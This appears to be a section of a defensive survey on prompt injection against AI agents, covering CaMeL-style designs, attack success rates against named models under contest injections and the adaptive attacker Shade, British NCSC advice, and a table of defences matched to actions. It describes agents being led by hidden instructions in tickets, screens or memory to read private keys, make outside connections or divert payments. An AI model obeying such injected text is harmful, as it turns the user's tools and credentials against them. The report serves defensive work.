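Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was a further 3.2 points below ordinary CaMeL's, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ran both versions without data policies, so multi-CaMeL's result of zero successful attacks doesn't cover attacks that only change a value inside a legitimate plan.

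*CaMeLoT* extends the design with temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. For example, the check could establish that approval always comes before payment.

### Training models to resist

In the same test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL's protection. Training a model to resist attacks is attractive because it protects tasks that no one can plan in advance, doesn't require customers to write policies or rebuild anything, and adds no alerts for analysts to read. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak to expose GPT-5.5's vulnerabilities.

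Resistance to attacks has improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, where the agent reads the screen and clicks, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% had succeeded, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes a comparison of models by Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan used 1,804 injections from public contests, choosing ones that had succeeded against several models. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Claude Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, but general safety classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs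 to an older model, Opus 4.8, as they would in the product. The other companies' models may have had extra safeguards.

Scores on such a collection depend on when the testers assembled it. For an earlier version, The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Gray Swan then added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the rate against the same model rose to 4.8%, although other changes to the test may have contributed.

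Anthropic also reports results for Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer Claude models, with 200 attempts each. The table gives results with extended reasoning on. The safeguards are probes that inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

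| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was more resistant than Opus 5 to the contest attacks but much less resistant to Shade. This may be partly because Shade's training suited some models better than others, or because Opus 4.8 answered some of Fable 5.1's requests. Either way, a buyer who saw only one of these tests could have picked the wrong model.

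The probes, which are detectors, cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. Even so, the attacker broke 18 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If the 2.05% success rate had applied equally to every attempt, 200 attempts at each scenario would have broken about 39 of them. Some settings are evidently far easier to attack than others, so the deterrence formula will be too pessimistic for some agents and too optimistic for others.

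Later Claude models seem at least as resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers. On the Gray Swan collection, Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly in graphical computer use, also where most attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

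The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. It also reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 card that browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still work on newer models when the additional safeguards are off.

An attack with a low success rate can still have many victims, because an attacker can send it to many agents. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise one agent on average. Anthropic described even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk when it published its browser results for Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

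### Britain's official advice

In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can normally repair such a program, but David C thinks they can't repair a language model.

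The resulting advice is mostly about design. A developer should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the agent has, and should restrict those tools with fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that read an outsider's ticket would lose access to the private key before it could follow any instructions in the ticket.

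Detection plays a smaller role in defense. David C warns against filters that block known phrases and against vendors who promise to stop prompt injection, but recommends logging enough to find suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

The post dates from December 2025, before much of the improvement in models' resistance to attacks. The Shade results still support its main point, because an attacker with enough attempts succeeded in some scenarios against every model, with or without probes.

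### Which defence for which task

A company can choose a defence for each kind of action by considering how much harm the action could do, how reliably software can recognise it and how easily someone can undo it.

| Treatment | When it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention by permissions | The harm would be severe and the task doesn't need the access | A shell for an agent that sorts public issues; private keys for one that summarises tickets |
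| Automatic blocking | The check is very precise, or a mistaken block costs little | A working credential in a prompt; a package whose hash matches known malware |
| Human review | The action is rare and hard to undo, and a person can find a fact that the detector lacks | A payment to a new bank account; a skill on which the evidence conflicts |
| Later investigation | The sign is weak or common, or appears only across several sessions | A first visit to a web domain; a memory entry that came from an outside document |

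Permissions come first because they hold even against a perfect injection. They also make detection easier. If an agent is not allowed to open private keys, its attempt to read one fails and leaves a record. An uncompromised agent may try this too, but a refused key request from an agent summarizing a ticket is a much better lead than an odd sentence in the ticket.

Restricting permissions helps least when the task requires the dangerous access. An agent setting up a server from a supplier's instructions has to use a key and make an outside connection. The company could limit the connection to one address and have an employee confirm that address with the supplier beforehand. The employee then makes one decision, using information from the supplier, instead of approving fifty commands.

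Automatic blocking suits checks with a definite answer, such as Uber's search for credentials. It can also suit less certain checks when the agent can find another way to finish the task, as Claude Code usually does. It is a poor choice for a text filter that stops whole tasks, because somebody loses their work with every false alarm.

Human review needs to be rare because analysts already face many alerts and users readily approve routine requests. The reviewer also needs something to check the request against. If a supplier's bank account changes, for example, the reviewer can call the supplier on a number the company already has.

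Weak signs are worth storing even if nobody looks at them immediately. An unfamiliar domain is useless as a daily alert, but after a theft, investigators may be able to use it to find which other machines the attacker reached. A lightweight text filter can help in the same way if it records suspicious passages without blocking them.

### Attacks with no published defence

Some attacks don't yet fit any of these treatments well. In an April 2026 survey, Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system attacked and the delay before harm. The seven parts are the underlying model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the supply of outside software, and governance. The four classes of delay cover harm that comes immediately, later in the same session, in a later session, or after an indefinite period, as when a component stays dormant until triggered.

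Seven of the resulting 28 categories had no defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Of the four undefended categories Chu names, two involve harm in a later session, through the underlying model or outside software, and two involve harm with no fixed time limit, through tools or outside software. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for harm in either timeframe, so developers could not use them to measure progress.

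Research is also thin on slow attacks against the higher levels of the system. Pairing coordination, outside software and governance with the two slower classes of attack gives six of the 28 categories, but these six received only 9 of 144 classifications (6.3%). Chu considers these threats the most severe.

The exact counts are uncertain because one person classified all the papers, and only 18 of them were mainly about defences. The search also left out most vendors' advisories and conference talks, so a company may have a working defence that is not in the survey. Other 2026 research, including the tests by Dash and colleagues, has begun to measure attacks through memory.

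Chu also argues that a detector confined to one part of the system can't detect an attack whose harmful content appears only in another. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice for memory attacks, which investigators can trace only with records of both the session in which the attack was planted and the session in which it took effect. A company that deletes its session records after 30 days could not connect a note planted in March with a theft in June.
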